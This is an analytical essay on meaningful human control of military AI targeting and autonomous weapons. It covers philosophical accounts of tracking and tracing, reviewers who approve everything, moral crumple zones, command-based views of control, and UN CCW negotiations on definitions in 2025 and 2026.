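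Guidance control and the refusal test can give different results. Suppose a reviewer studies a target carefully and approves it, but a superior would have reinstated the target if she had rejected it. Under the refusal test she was not the operator, because she could not have changed the result. But she had guidance control, because she approved the attack for her own reasons, and she may share the blame for it. The International Criminal Court has similarly accepted that a person used as a tool can be guilty.

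### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn Fischer and Ravizza's conditions into two necessary conditions for control over a whole system, including its people, software and machines. The first, tracking, requires that the system be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances" and that people be able to demonstrate and verify this. The number of devices between a person and the final effect does not matter.

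They explain tracking with Robert Nozick's theory that a belief must follow the truth to count as knowledge. In their example, a tennis fan sees Roger Federer at match point in a Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final. Federer does go on to win, so the fan's belief is true, but it is not knowledge because the fan would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

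A targeting system that tracks the presence of children, and people's reasons for sparing them, would meet three requirements:

- If children are present, the system detects them.
- If no children are present, the system does not report any.
- If people's relevant reasons change, the system's behaviour changes to match.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must meet both of these requirements:

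- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react morally to them because of those effects and their own role.

The name "tracing" comes from the idea that responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. If someone had secretly drugged the driver instead, responsibility would trace back to that person. Similarly, responsibility for a hasty approval may trace back to the officer who allowed only 20 seconds for it.

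### The supervisor who approves everything

In a hypothetical case, a supervisor approves every target that the software nominates. The software nominates a house because a fighter's phone connects from there every night. In one version of the case, the fighter lives alone. In another, a displaced family moved in yesterday, and the software has no data about them. The supervisor presses the button in both versions, so the decision is not responsive to the family's presence.

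The supervisor's approval does not respond to a change in people's reasons either. Suppose headquarters decides at noon to stop attacking homes at night, but nobody updates the software. The supervisor still approves an attack on a home that night. If engineers had added the new rule, the software would have removed the home from the list without the supervisor's involvement.

Pressing the button to approve an attack does not satisfy the tracing condition either. A log may record who approved the attack, but it is not evidence that the person understood the system. The supervisor may not know how often the software is wrong, and may assume that the engineers or the commander will answer for its mistakes.

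A supervisor who approved everything could still satisfy the tracing condition by knowing that one nomination in ten was wrong and that others would hold them to account for the deaths. Like the person who tosses a coin, this supervisor could not blame the method. But the condition depends on the supervisor's knowledge, which they would have whether or not they pressed the button.

### A system with no one at the button

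A system can also satisfy both conditions without anyone approving its attacks. For example, a ship's captain might run a Phalanx gun in automatic mode on the open sea, knowing from its test results that it may mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. The captain would therefore switch it off when friendly aircraft are near, and would expect to answer for any error. In these conditions, the gun would need to respond to only a few facts, such as an object's speed and course, to do what the captain wants.

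The captain helps the gun satisfy the tracking condition by controlling when and where it operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under meaningful human control if it has its own lane.

A weapon in a town would have to respond to many more facts. It would have to distinguish fighters from civilians and recognise civilians who seem to have joined an armed resistance. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that the robots of the time could not do this. AI has since become much better at recognising objects and people, but an armed force would still have to show that a particular weapon responds to the right facts in a particular town.

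Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, think that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argues that commanders can keep enough control by following NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require a person at the moment of attack, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Commanders would have to know how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could take it over and how well its operators have trained, and a rule requiring this knowledge does not ensure that commanders have it.

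### Control and role reversal

This account is about control over a whole system, whereas role reversal happens in a particular decision. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even when the roles are reversed, or lack that control without any reversal.

| Case | Role reversal? | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot follows a collision alarm | Yes, open | Yes, for keeping aircraft apart | Yes, if regulators and engineers understand the system and their responsibility |
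| A reviewer approves everything on an untested list | Yes, concealed | Not demonstrated | No, if nobody understands the list's errors |
| A gun fires by itself at sea under an informed captain | No | Yes, within limits | Yes |
| A weapon that nobody understands selects and attacks targets in a town | No | No | No |

A role reversal therefore does not always mean that humans lose control. The reversal is most troubling if the machine's output determines an attack and nobody involved understands how the machine might go wrong.

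The account also helps with the problem that a loop defined broadly enough always includes a person. Tracing requires at least one person in that loop to understand the weapon and their own responsibility for its effects, so having sent the weapon is not enough.

But the account cannot replace the tests for role reversal. Suppose a targeting program follows the law very reliably, its engineers understand it and accept responsibility, and a reviewer approves everything it nominates. The system may satisfy both of the account's conditions even though the reviewer is only the program's tool. An army that described the reviewer as a second check would mislead people, because the reviewer would catch none of the program's remaining errors.

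### Whose reasons count

People involved in an attack may disagree about what the weapon should do. A soldier may want to fire at a house, while the commander wants to save ammunition and the law forbids the attack because of the people inside. If the weapon holds fire, it responds to the law and the commander but not to the soldier.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human and relevant. A system can satisfy tracking without responding to its operator's reasons if it responds sufficiently to those of designers, commanders or legislators. They concede that people can disagree about which reasons are relevant, and that the definition alone cannot settle the disagreement. This is a gap, but armed forces face the same question of relevance when they give orders to human soldiers, and the laws of war answer part of it.

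One proposal ranks reasons by how directly they influence the system's behaviour. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes a version by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio for self-driving cars. In their example, a driver asks to take the wheel, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control. Her wish to steer is a "proximal" reason, close to the car's immediate behaviour, while safety is a more "distal" one. The car acts on a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.

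An army could misuse this rule by treating every reason from headquarters as more distal, and therefore more important, than a soldier's. A soldier who sees children in a doorway has an immediate reason not to fire, but that reason serves the general aim of sparing civilians. A reason's importance should therefore depend on its content, not on the rank of the person who has it.

Herman Veluwenkamp also proposes that a system should track only normative reasons, which actually count in favour of an action, and not people's motives. Kozlovski objects that a car might then reject a gambling addict's request to go to a casino, which seems to go too far. The proposal is more appealing for weapons, since few people would object if a missile aborted a strike on a hospital.

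The choice matters when a commander has bad aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They say that the weapon satisfies tracking because it responds to what this commander wants. The same weapon would fail tracking if a well-meaning commander used it, mistakenly believing that it would spare civilians. This seemingly odd result makes sense if control is about responsibility, because the first commander got the attack they intended. Under Veluwenkamp's proposal, the weapon would fail tracking in both cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that meaningful human control does not by itself make a system's behaviour morally good.

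### When reasons do not settle the choice

Even if everyone agrees on which reasons count, those reasons may not favour one option over the others. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and argues that the theory of meaningful human control has not dealt with it.

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither may be better than the other, but they do not seem equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, but for many people it would not. There may also be no common unit for measuring their value.

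Kozlovski's military example is a mutiny over unpaid wages and poor conditions. The commanding officer could negotiate or punish, and must weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A programmer could give each consideration a number and calculate a best response, but Kozlovski considers this absurd because several responses may be reasonable. Tracking only normative reasons does not help, since those are often the ones that fail to settle the choice. Ranking reasons also fails if it requires a precise value for each one.

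This last criticism may be too strong, because a ranking need not use numbers. An army could put legal prohibitions first, the mission's aims second and convenience third, without saying how much more each one matters. But the ranking would not help the army choose between two considerations at the same level, such as the safety of two villages.

The objection also leaves open the possibility that a system is responsive to reasons when it has to choose between reasonable options. Tracking could require the system to reject clearly wrong options and then let it choose any of the rest. People make choices like this too, and Fischer and Ravizza require only moderate responsiveness.

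A greater problem is that the software may make the choice that remains when more than one plan is lawful. For example, two lawful plans might capture a bridge, one riskier for the soldiers and the other more damaging to the town. If the software always recommends the plan that protects the soldiers and officers always accept it, the software decides how the army weighs soldiers' lives against the town. The system may satisfy tracking, but the operator and tool have switched roles for that decision.

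A program's explanation may not show why it chose one option over another. In one of Kozlovski's examples, a meal-planning program recommends a banana because it is creamy. Creaminess is a reason to choose the banana, but it does not explain why the program preferred it to a pear, which is sweet. Likewise, a military program might give the protection of soldiers as its reason for choosing a plan, but omit what that plan sacrifices compared with the alternative. An officer would need to see both plans and the trade-off between them.

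Kozlovski suggests that software could flag such cases for people to decide, but acknowledges that the software could be much less useful if these cases are common. If a program flagged 100 of 400 daily nominations and each flagged nomination took ten minutes to consider, one reviewer would need almost 17 hours a day. The software could instead apply a more precise standard that settles the choice. People would have to choose that standard openly, or the programmer would be making the decision for them.

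### The difficulty of measuring tracking

Tracking is hard to measure because it depends on what a system would do in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that was trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It appeared to work well, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs.

Suppose that 95 of 100 wolf photographs contain snow and only 5 of 100 husky photographs do. A program that labels every snowy photograph "wolf" and every other photograph "husky" gets 190 of 200 right, or 95%, but it mislabels every husky in snow. Testing it on huskies in snow would reveal this problem more clearly than testing it on more photographs with the same proportions.

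The difference *d* − *f* can measure how well a reviewer responds to one fact, such as whether a nomination is wrong. Testing a whole targeting system is harder because many facts may matter, including who is in the building, whether they are wounded and whether they are trying to surrender. Ten true-or-false facts produce 1,024 combinations, and twenty produce more than a million, so testers would have to select the most important combinations and agree on the right answer for each. People's reasons can also change after the test.

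Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliable a system must be. This is sensible, since human soldiers make mistakes too, but it makes tracking a matter of degree. Whether a weapon counts as "under control" therefore depends partly on how many errors of each kind people are willing to accept.

### From conditions to design requirements

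Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, turn the two conditions into four properties that engineers can work towards:

1. The system has an explicit set of situations in which it may operate, with moral as well as technical limits.
2. People and software have compatible representations of the task, their roles and each other's abilities.
3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
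4. Explicit links connect the system's actions to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first property distinguishes what a system can do from what it ought to do. A hammer can be a weapon, but people ought to use it for nails. The distinction is useful for weapons because a military force could rule out using one in a town even if it would work there. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that moral limits are hard to quantify and will remain blurred. They want people to decide when a system may depart from those limits.

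The third property is probably the most useful for supervisors. It requires that a person's responsibility not exceed their authority, and that their authority not exceed their ability. For instance, a manager may have the final say over hiring but lack real control if they merely sign off on software's recommendations. The reviewer in the earlier example had time to reject at most 35 of the 40 wrong targets on the list, so under this property the force could not fairly hold them responsible for missing the other five.

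To meet the fourth property, designers would have to log the relevant human decisions, from design to use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may require more than the original tracing condition did. Logs would help investigators, but if they recorded only the final approval, investigators would put all the blame on the reviewer. The logs should also record who set the time limit, who chose the cut-off score and what information the reviewer had.

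*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews other attempts to apply the idea. For self-driving cars, Calvert and colleagues devised a score for how far each person involved can exercise meaningful control. Calvert finds tracking harder to capture, because people have to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. His general framework maps the people and organisations around a machine, from its user to regulators and society, and how each can influence it.

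Work on weapons has been slower, and Calvert describes progress in defence as stalled. Kwik's framework concentrates on the operator and leaves out many other people who influence a weapon. Another framework, by Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues, covers the technology, its users and the institutions that govern it, each before, during and after deployment. These nine areas give investigators places to look for responsibility beyond the operator's console.

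In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), David Abbink, a co-author of the four properties, said that researchers had not yet really translated them into practical system design. He wanted experiments to test whether changes in technology and organisation alter people's experience of responsibility. Such experiments would also need to measure whether people can change the outcome, because a person may feel responsible without having much control.

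### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when a system causes harm and nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility, such as knowledge and control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this could happen even if nobody meant to misuse a weapon. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Together they have the understanding that tracing requires, but no single person has all of it.

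A government could respond by declaring the commander responsible for everything the weapon does. This may work for compensation, since some laws make people pay for harm they did not intend or foresee. Criminal responsibility usually requires more, such as knowledge, intention and an opportunity to act otherwise. Convicting a commander without these would be unfair, and courts might refuse to do it. Training commanders to understand the weapon would be a better remedy, because it could also prevent the harm.

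Decision-support systems can create gaps even when a person makes the formal decision. Kozlovski discusses a case by Kevin Baum and colleagues in which a manager called Herbert rejects a job applicant, April, on the advice of accredited software. Herbert does not know, and has no reason to suspect, that the software is biased against Black women, so he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her.

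Kozlovski separates three kinds of responsibility in this case. Herbert is not accountable, in the sense of deserving blame, because he lacked the necessary knowledge. He is not answerable, because he cannot explain why the software rejected April. The discrimination is not attributable to him either, because it does not express his values. A reviewer who approves an attack may be in a similar position if the software has mistaken a civil defence worker for a fighter and does not show the reasons for its classification.

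Better explanations would help some reviewers, but they would not solve every problem. An explanation may not reflect how the software reached its result, and a reviewer with 20 seconds may not have time to read it. Reviewers may also be responsible for their own ignorance if, for example, they had the time and opportunity to ask about the error rate and chose not to.

Philosophers disagree about whether true responsibility gaps exist. Perhaps investigators can nearly always find someone who was careless earlier, such as an official who approved a weapon without adequate tests. Even so, that person may be hard to identify, and the public may already have blamed someone else.

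### The moral crumple zone

The person who gets the blame is often the one closest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who had only limited control over what happened.

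One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also put off repairs to equipment that had been causing trouble for weeks. Early newspaper reports nevertheless mostly blamed human error by the operators.

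The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how rules can produce the same result. Airbus knew that ice could block the speed sensors and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. Certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish argues that if the autopilot meets this rule but hands over in a crisis the crew cannot manage, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

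In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the car's original automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and the driver might face charges.

The driver had been looking down, and police later said she had probably been streaming a television show. This makes the case less clear than Elish's other examples, because an attentive driver might have braked. But Bainbridge had warned that people do badly at the kind of task Uber gave her. It seems fair to blame both the driver for looking away and the company for relying on her attention.

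Not every accident creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who reported pain. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of unfair blame right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has worked out the cause.

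Military inquiries do not always blame the person closest to the event. The British inquiry into the 2003 Patriot shootdown, for example, did not blame the crew. But it had months to investigate, and public opinion may form much sooner.

More information about the limits of control may not change that opinion. Abbink reports that in simulation studies at Delft, people held drivers of automated cars responsible even when they knew the drivers could not reasonably have intervened. If people judge soldiers the same way, a reviewer with 20 seconds for each target could take most of the blame even after an inquiry published the time limit.

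## Control as goal setting, as command and as a legal duty

Armed forces and diplomats more often judge control by whether people achieve their goals, whether commanders are in command or whether someone has met a legal duty. They seldom describe it as responsiveness to reasons. These ideas lead to different conclusions about a supervisor who approves everything, and states are now negotiating rules that depend on them.

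### Setting and achieving goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people discuss losing control of AI without first establishing what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that someone wants and that is not already certain to happen. Wanting the sun to rise therefore doesn't give anyone control over the sunrise.

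Control in this sense is not mainly power over something else. Chin and colleagues point out that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. They also argue that people can lose control without a machine gaining it. For instance, an army could lose control of its campaign, without anyone else gaining it, if unreliable software disrupted its supplies.

Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goals an "entity" and whatever the entity uses to achieve them a "system". A brigade commander is an entity whose system may include software, reviewers and guns. The reviewers are entities too, because they have goals of their own. An entity needs four things to be in control:

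1. It can set goals and change them later.
2. Its system has a working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes and repeats the cycle until it reaches the goal.
3. Its system has "requisite variety", which means enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
4. The goals of the system's parts are sufficiently aligned with the overall goal and with one another.

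Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy's rocket launchers without killing civilians. The first requirement is not met if the commander decides to stop night attacks but cannot get the change into the software. The second is not met if the information is out of date, as the database entry for the school in Minab was.

The third requirement covers time and available responses as well as firepower. The reviewer with time for only 35 rejections a day lacked the capacity to deal with 40 errors. A reviewer who can only approve or reject also cannot choose to wait, which is the right decision when a launcher is beside a school that will be empty by evening. The fourth requirement fails if superiors judge reviewers by how many targets they process, because a reviewer may then care more about clearing the queue than about sparing civilians.

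Control is relative to a particular entity and level of goal, so a commander can be in control when the operator is not. If the software is accurate enough, the force destroys the launchers and spares the civilians even though the operator's review contributes nothing. Conversely, an operator can clear every queue on time while the commander's campaign fails.

Whether a supervisor who approves everything provides control therefore depends on whose goal is at stake and how demanding it is. If software nominates 400 targets a day and one nomination in a thousand is wrong, a commander who wants at least 99% of attacks to hit genuine targets will succeed practically every day. A commander who wants no wrong attacks will succeed on only about two days in three, since 0.999⁴⁰⁰ is about 0.67. The first commander is in control and the second is not, even though the list and the reviewer are the same.

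This flexibility is also a weakness. A commander who cares only about destroying launchers can be in control while the software in effect determines which bystanders die. Chin and colleagues could correctly reply that the bystanders have lost control of what matters to them, but an army still needs to know whose control to protect. Their definition also does not require a person to consider each death. Anyone who thinks this essential would have to make it one of the goals, and any concealed reversal would then necessarily defeat that goal.

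### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) start from military doctrine. They think meaningful human control is too limiting because it assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people micromanage them. They argue that as machines become more autonomous, people move from controlling them to commanding them.

Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues use, distinguishes command from control. Command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Many Western armed forces also practise "mission command", which dates back to the Prussian army. The commander explains an operation's purpose and desired result, sets the acceptable risk and monitors progress, while subordinates make most of the local decisions.

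Under meaningful human command, a reviewer's empty approval need not matter if the commander has set the mission, its limits and the acceptable risk, and keeps checking the results. Such a reviewer still falls short of the standards of mission command, which gives subordinates a duty to use their initiative. A lieutenant ordered to hold a road until dark so that a convoy can pass should move if the convoy takes another road. Likewise, a reviewer who knows that the commander wants to spare civilians should speak up when the target list includes a family home.

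It is less clear whether software can take the lieutenant's place. Hepworth and colleagues go through the principles of mission command, such as trust and understanding the commander's intent, and answer "yes and no" for several of them when the subordinate is a machine. Language models can now work from a written statement of intent, so software need not follow an order literally. But trust under Australian doctrine depends on competence at the assigned task, and a commander would need test results to know how competent the software is.

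The proposal solves part of the problem. Suppose a commander has ten reviewers who each approve all 400 nominations they receive each day, and one nomination in ten is wrong. Each day the commander's staff thoroughly recheck 40 of the 4,000 nominations. They will find at least one error on more than 98% of days, and after a week or two they will have a good estimate of the error rate. The commander can then suspend the software or restrict it to certain kinds of target. But on an average day the staff will find only 4 of the 400 errors. The commander can therefore control the policy, but someone else has to catch the mistakes in individual cases.

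Without such checks, meaningful human command only moves the reversal up the chain of command. The Israeli commanders whose daily reports did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm had full authority but lacked the information to use it well. An army could also misuse the idea by calling a commander "in command" of thousands of attacks when the commander knows only how many there were.

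### Five purposes of control

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argues that people who call for human control often fail to say what it is for. She identifies five purposes and argues that each calls for different institutions. For targeting, the institutions might look like this:

| Purpose | Possible institution | Effect of a supervisor who approves everything |
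|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Tests of the software and the reviewers on known errors | None, since the supervisor catches no errors |
| Responsibility and accountability | Named officers who know the error rate and set the limits | Harmful if the supervisor takes the blame for them |
| Morality and dignity | A person who considers each attack on people | None, since nobody considers the attack |
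| Democratic engagement and consent | Public debate and scrutiny by legislators before deployment | Harmful if legislators believe the review is real |
| Institutional stability | Legal review and a chain of command that people can rely on | Reassuring at first, but damaging once people find out |

Davidovic's approach explains why people who support human control can disagree about a particular weapon. An engineer concerned with safety may want to remove the human approver from a close-in gun because the approver is slow. Someone concerned with dignity may accept this when the gun shoots at missiles, but not when a similar weapon shoots at people.

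However, a list of purposes cannot settle conflicts between them. If tests showed that software killed fewer civilians without a careful reviewer than with one, removing the reviewer would be safer, but keeping one might better respect dignity. The army would have to decide which purpose mattered more, and Davidovic's list would at least make it clear that there was a choice to make.

### Agency shared between people and machines

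The accounts so far treat the person and the machine as separate parties. Political theorist Elke Schwarz questions this in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2021). She argues that working within such a system shapes and limits people's capacity for moral judgment, and doubts that they can meaningfully control weapons that rely on AI. International relations scholar Ingvild Bode describes agency as distributed between people and machines in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025).

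On this view, the question of who controls whom may have no simple answer. Suppose a new reviewer studies thousands of the software's past nominations to learn who is likely to be a fighter. She comes to believe, as the software's scores imply, that men who often change phones are probably fighters. Later she reviews each target carefully and rejects those that seem wrong to her. She passes the refusal test because her rejections change the result, but she judges targets partly by criteria she learned from the software.

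Because the new reviewer has learned to copy the software's judgments, she finds fewer of its errors. If the software wrongly nominates 100 civilians, an analyst who learned the work from raw intelligence might reject 80 of them. The new reviewer might reject only 10, because she makes the same mistakes as the software. Both are honest and careful, and both may believe they are independent. The refusal test does not detect this influence, so an army also needs to ask where its reviewers learned to judge.

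By the same reasoning, when a supervisor approves everything, the display, the deadline, the training and the categories on the screen all contribute to the approval, so the supervisor has not simply handed a decision to a machine.

Attributing agency to everyone and everything involved in an attack risks leaving nobody to answer for it. Investigators can avoid this by asking who could have changed each thing that shaped the decision. For example, an officer could have extended the deadline, and an engineer could have displayed the evidence behind a score.

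### The American directive

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which is due for an update, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation.

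The directive treats control both as command and as achieving goals. It mentions commanders as well as operators, so a commander may exercise the judgment before a weapon is launched. It also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. If the weapon can't do so, it must stop or seek further input from an operator.

A concealed reversal would not necessarily breach the design rule, because a weapon can allow judgment that nobody exercises. If a Patriot displayed enough information to expose a false track and its crew approved the shot without looking, the design would still be adequate. A display that hid the information or left no time to use it might breach the rule. The directive separately requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war, which a crew that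 never looked would have trouble doing.

The directive leaves a larger gap in its coverage of target lists. It excludes software that only makes recommendations, so a reviewer could approve every target such software lists without the directive applying to the review, though the law of war still would.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. It covers military uses of AI in general, including decision-support systems.

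States that endorse the declaration agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses of AI. They also agree to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand the systems' limits, so that they can make judgments that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. Like the tracing condition, the declaration connects control with understanding, and it places much of the responsibility on the chain of command.

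A force that gave untrained reviewers a long list and told them only to check each person's sex would violate these commitments. It is less clear whether a force would violate them if it trained its reviewers well but allowed them 20 seconds per target. The training is meant to enable good judgments, and such a deadline would defeat that purpose, but the declaration sets no minimum time. The evidence that training reduces automation bias is also mixed. In any case, no court could enforce the commitments.

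### Judgement and control at the United Nations

States are negotiating a possible treaty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 states parties and decides by consensus. Its group of governmental experts replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand.

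The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) allowed for control beforehand. It called for a responsible chain of command in which a person assesses legal obligations, and for limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks. A weapon was not to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and either people had to be able to deactivate it in time or it had to be able to disable itself. The draft also urged states to reduce automation bias as much as possible.

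In the group's last week of talks, ending 4 September 2026, delegates argued about changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, includes much of the argument. Israel supported the change because the old order could suggest that people must continuously control the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to apply to both judgement and control. Under the new order, someone could argue that a technical limit, such as a boundary programmed into a drone, counts as sufficient control.

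Delegates also had different ideas of control:

- Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Its example was air defence, where a threat may be only seconds away.
- Britain described a form of command, in which people make the judgements that the law requires and armed forces carry them out through measures that govern both people and equipment.
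- The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. This resembles control as achieving a goal.
- Bangladesh worried that "indirect" control could make human involvement merely remote or procedural.

Bangladesh's worry is a very good description of a concealed reversal. But Britain and the ICRC are right that a person can control what a weapon does without steering it, as the captain does with a close-in gun at sea.

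The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch later described it as requiring control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Turkey had already said for the record, in a session that the United Nations also transcribed, that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

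The requirement best fits the idea of control as command, together with the ICRC's idea of controlling effects. A reviewer's failure to judge would probably not breach the requirement if a commander had properly judged the likely effects of that attack. If nobody in the chain of command had judged those effects, the attack would lack human judgement.

### Whether the UN definition covers a concealed reversal

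The requirement applies only to lethal autonomous weapon systems, so its scope depends on how these weapons are defined. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes the definition that the group adopted, which covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and lethally engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

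In ordinary language, a reviewer who presses "approve" has intervened, so a system that needs this approval would fall outside the definition even if the reviewer approves everything. One could reply that the reviewer intervenes but does not really operate the system, since the machine's output determines what happens, but delegates probably did not have this distinction in mind.

The July 2024 draft dealt with the problem directly by also including in the definition weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36, the campaign group behind the phrase "meaningful human control", supported this wording in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) as a way to prevent loopholes. The December 2025 draft no longer contained the phrase about nominal input.

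The adopted definition may still cover some concealed reversals, because it depends on what a system can do. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that a system's designed purpose or primary function does not matter. The definition would therefore probably cover a Patriot in semi-automatic mode, since it can fire by itself in automatic mode.

Sari points out that the definition may also cover more than its drafters intended. Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon to be "functionally integrated", while the adopted version requires only that they operate together. In a network of sensors, software and weapons, different parts may find, confirm and attack each target. Software that produces a target list could count as part of an autonomous weapon if the whole network could attack without a person. States might then have to review the legality of software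 they had never considered a weapon.

The definition also depends on who chose the target. According to in den Bosch, a system can fall outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen a specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation. It stays within the definition if they have only described a class of objects and the system picks among them. A missile salvo fired at a line of tanks that an officer has identified would therefore be treated differently from a missile that searches a kill box.

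In another United Nations transcript, one delegation argued that once people have determined the target, a human has already made the critical judgement. This is reasonable if they chose the target themselves. But in a concealed reversal, a person only accepts the software's choice and is still recorded as having chosen the target. By the delegation's reasoning, an approval given without judgement could then exempt a system from the rules that require human judgement.

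### What the 2026 conference decided

The states parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the group's report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, kept them from agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. They instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. One campaign counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

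The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and it had said in September that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. If Russia's position prevailed, a concealed reversal of roles would be very unlikely to breach the instrument, because a state could declare that its own reviewers' approvals were sufficient human control.

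The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed stricter rules, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects can change status, as in its example of a civilian bus that carries troops and then returns to civilian use before the attack. These limits would reduce the harm when nobody exercises judgement, since a weapon that may attack only warships has fewer chances to kill a civilian by mistake. They would not cover a system that targets a list of people if a reviewer approves each one and that approval keeps the system outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

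The drafters could close this gap by restoring the words on nominal human input, but they would have to define "nominal". A minimum number of seconds or clicks would be easy to check, but reviewers could meet it without thinking. A better rule would require a force to put known errors among the nominations during exercises and show that its reviewers reject most of them. States may be unwilling to share the results, but they could still agree to run the tests.

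## What automation bias is and what is wrong with it

Reviewers may approve known errors in an exercise because they have a short deadline, were ordered to approve everything or lack skill. They may also do so because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, despite available evidence to the contrary. These causes need different remedies, and different people are to blame for them.

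### Errors of commission and omission

An error of commission is acting on a wrong automated cue. For example, a pilot shuts down an engine because a computer displays a fire warning, although the engine's gauges are normal. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no cue. If an aircraft drifts from its planned altitude and the autopilot gives no alert, the pilot might not notice that the altimeter reading differs from the flight plan.

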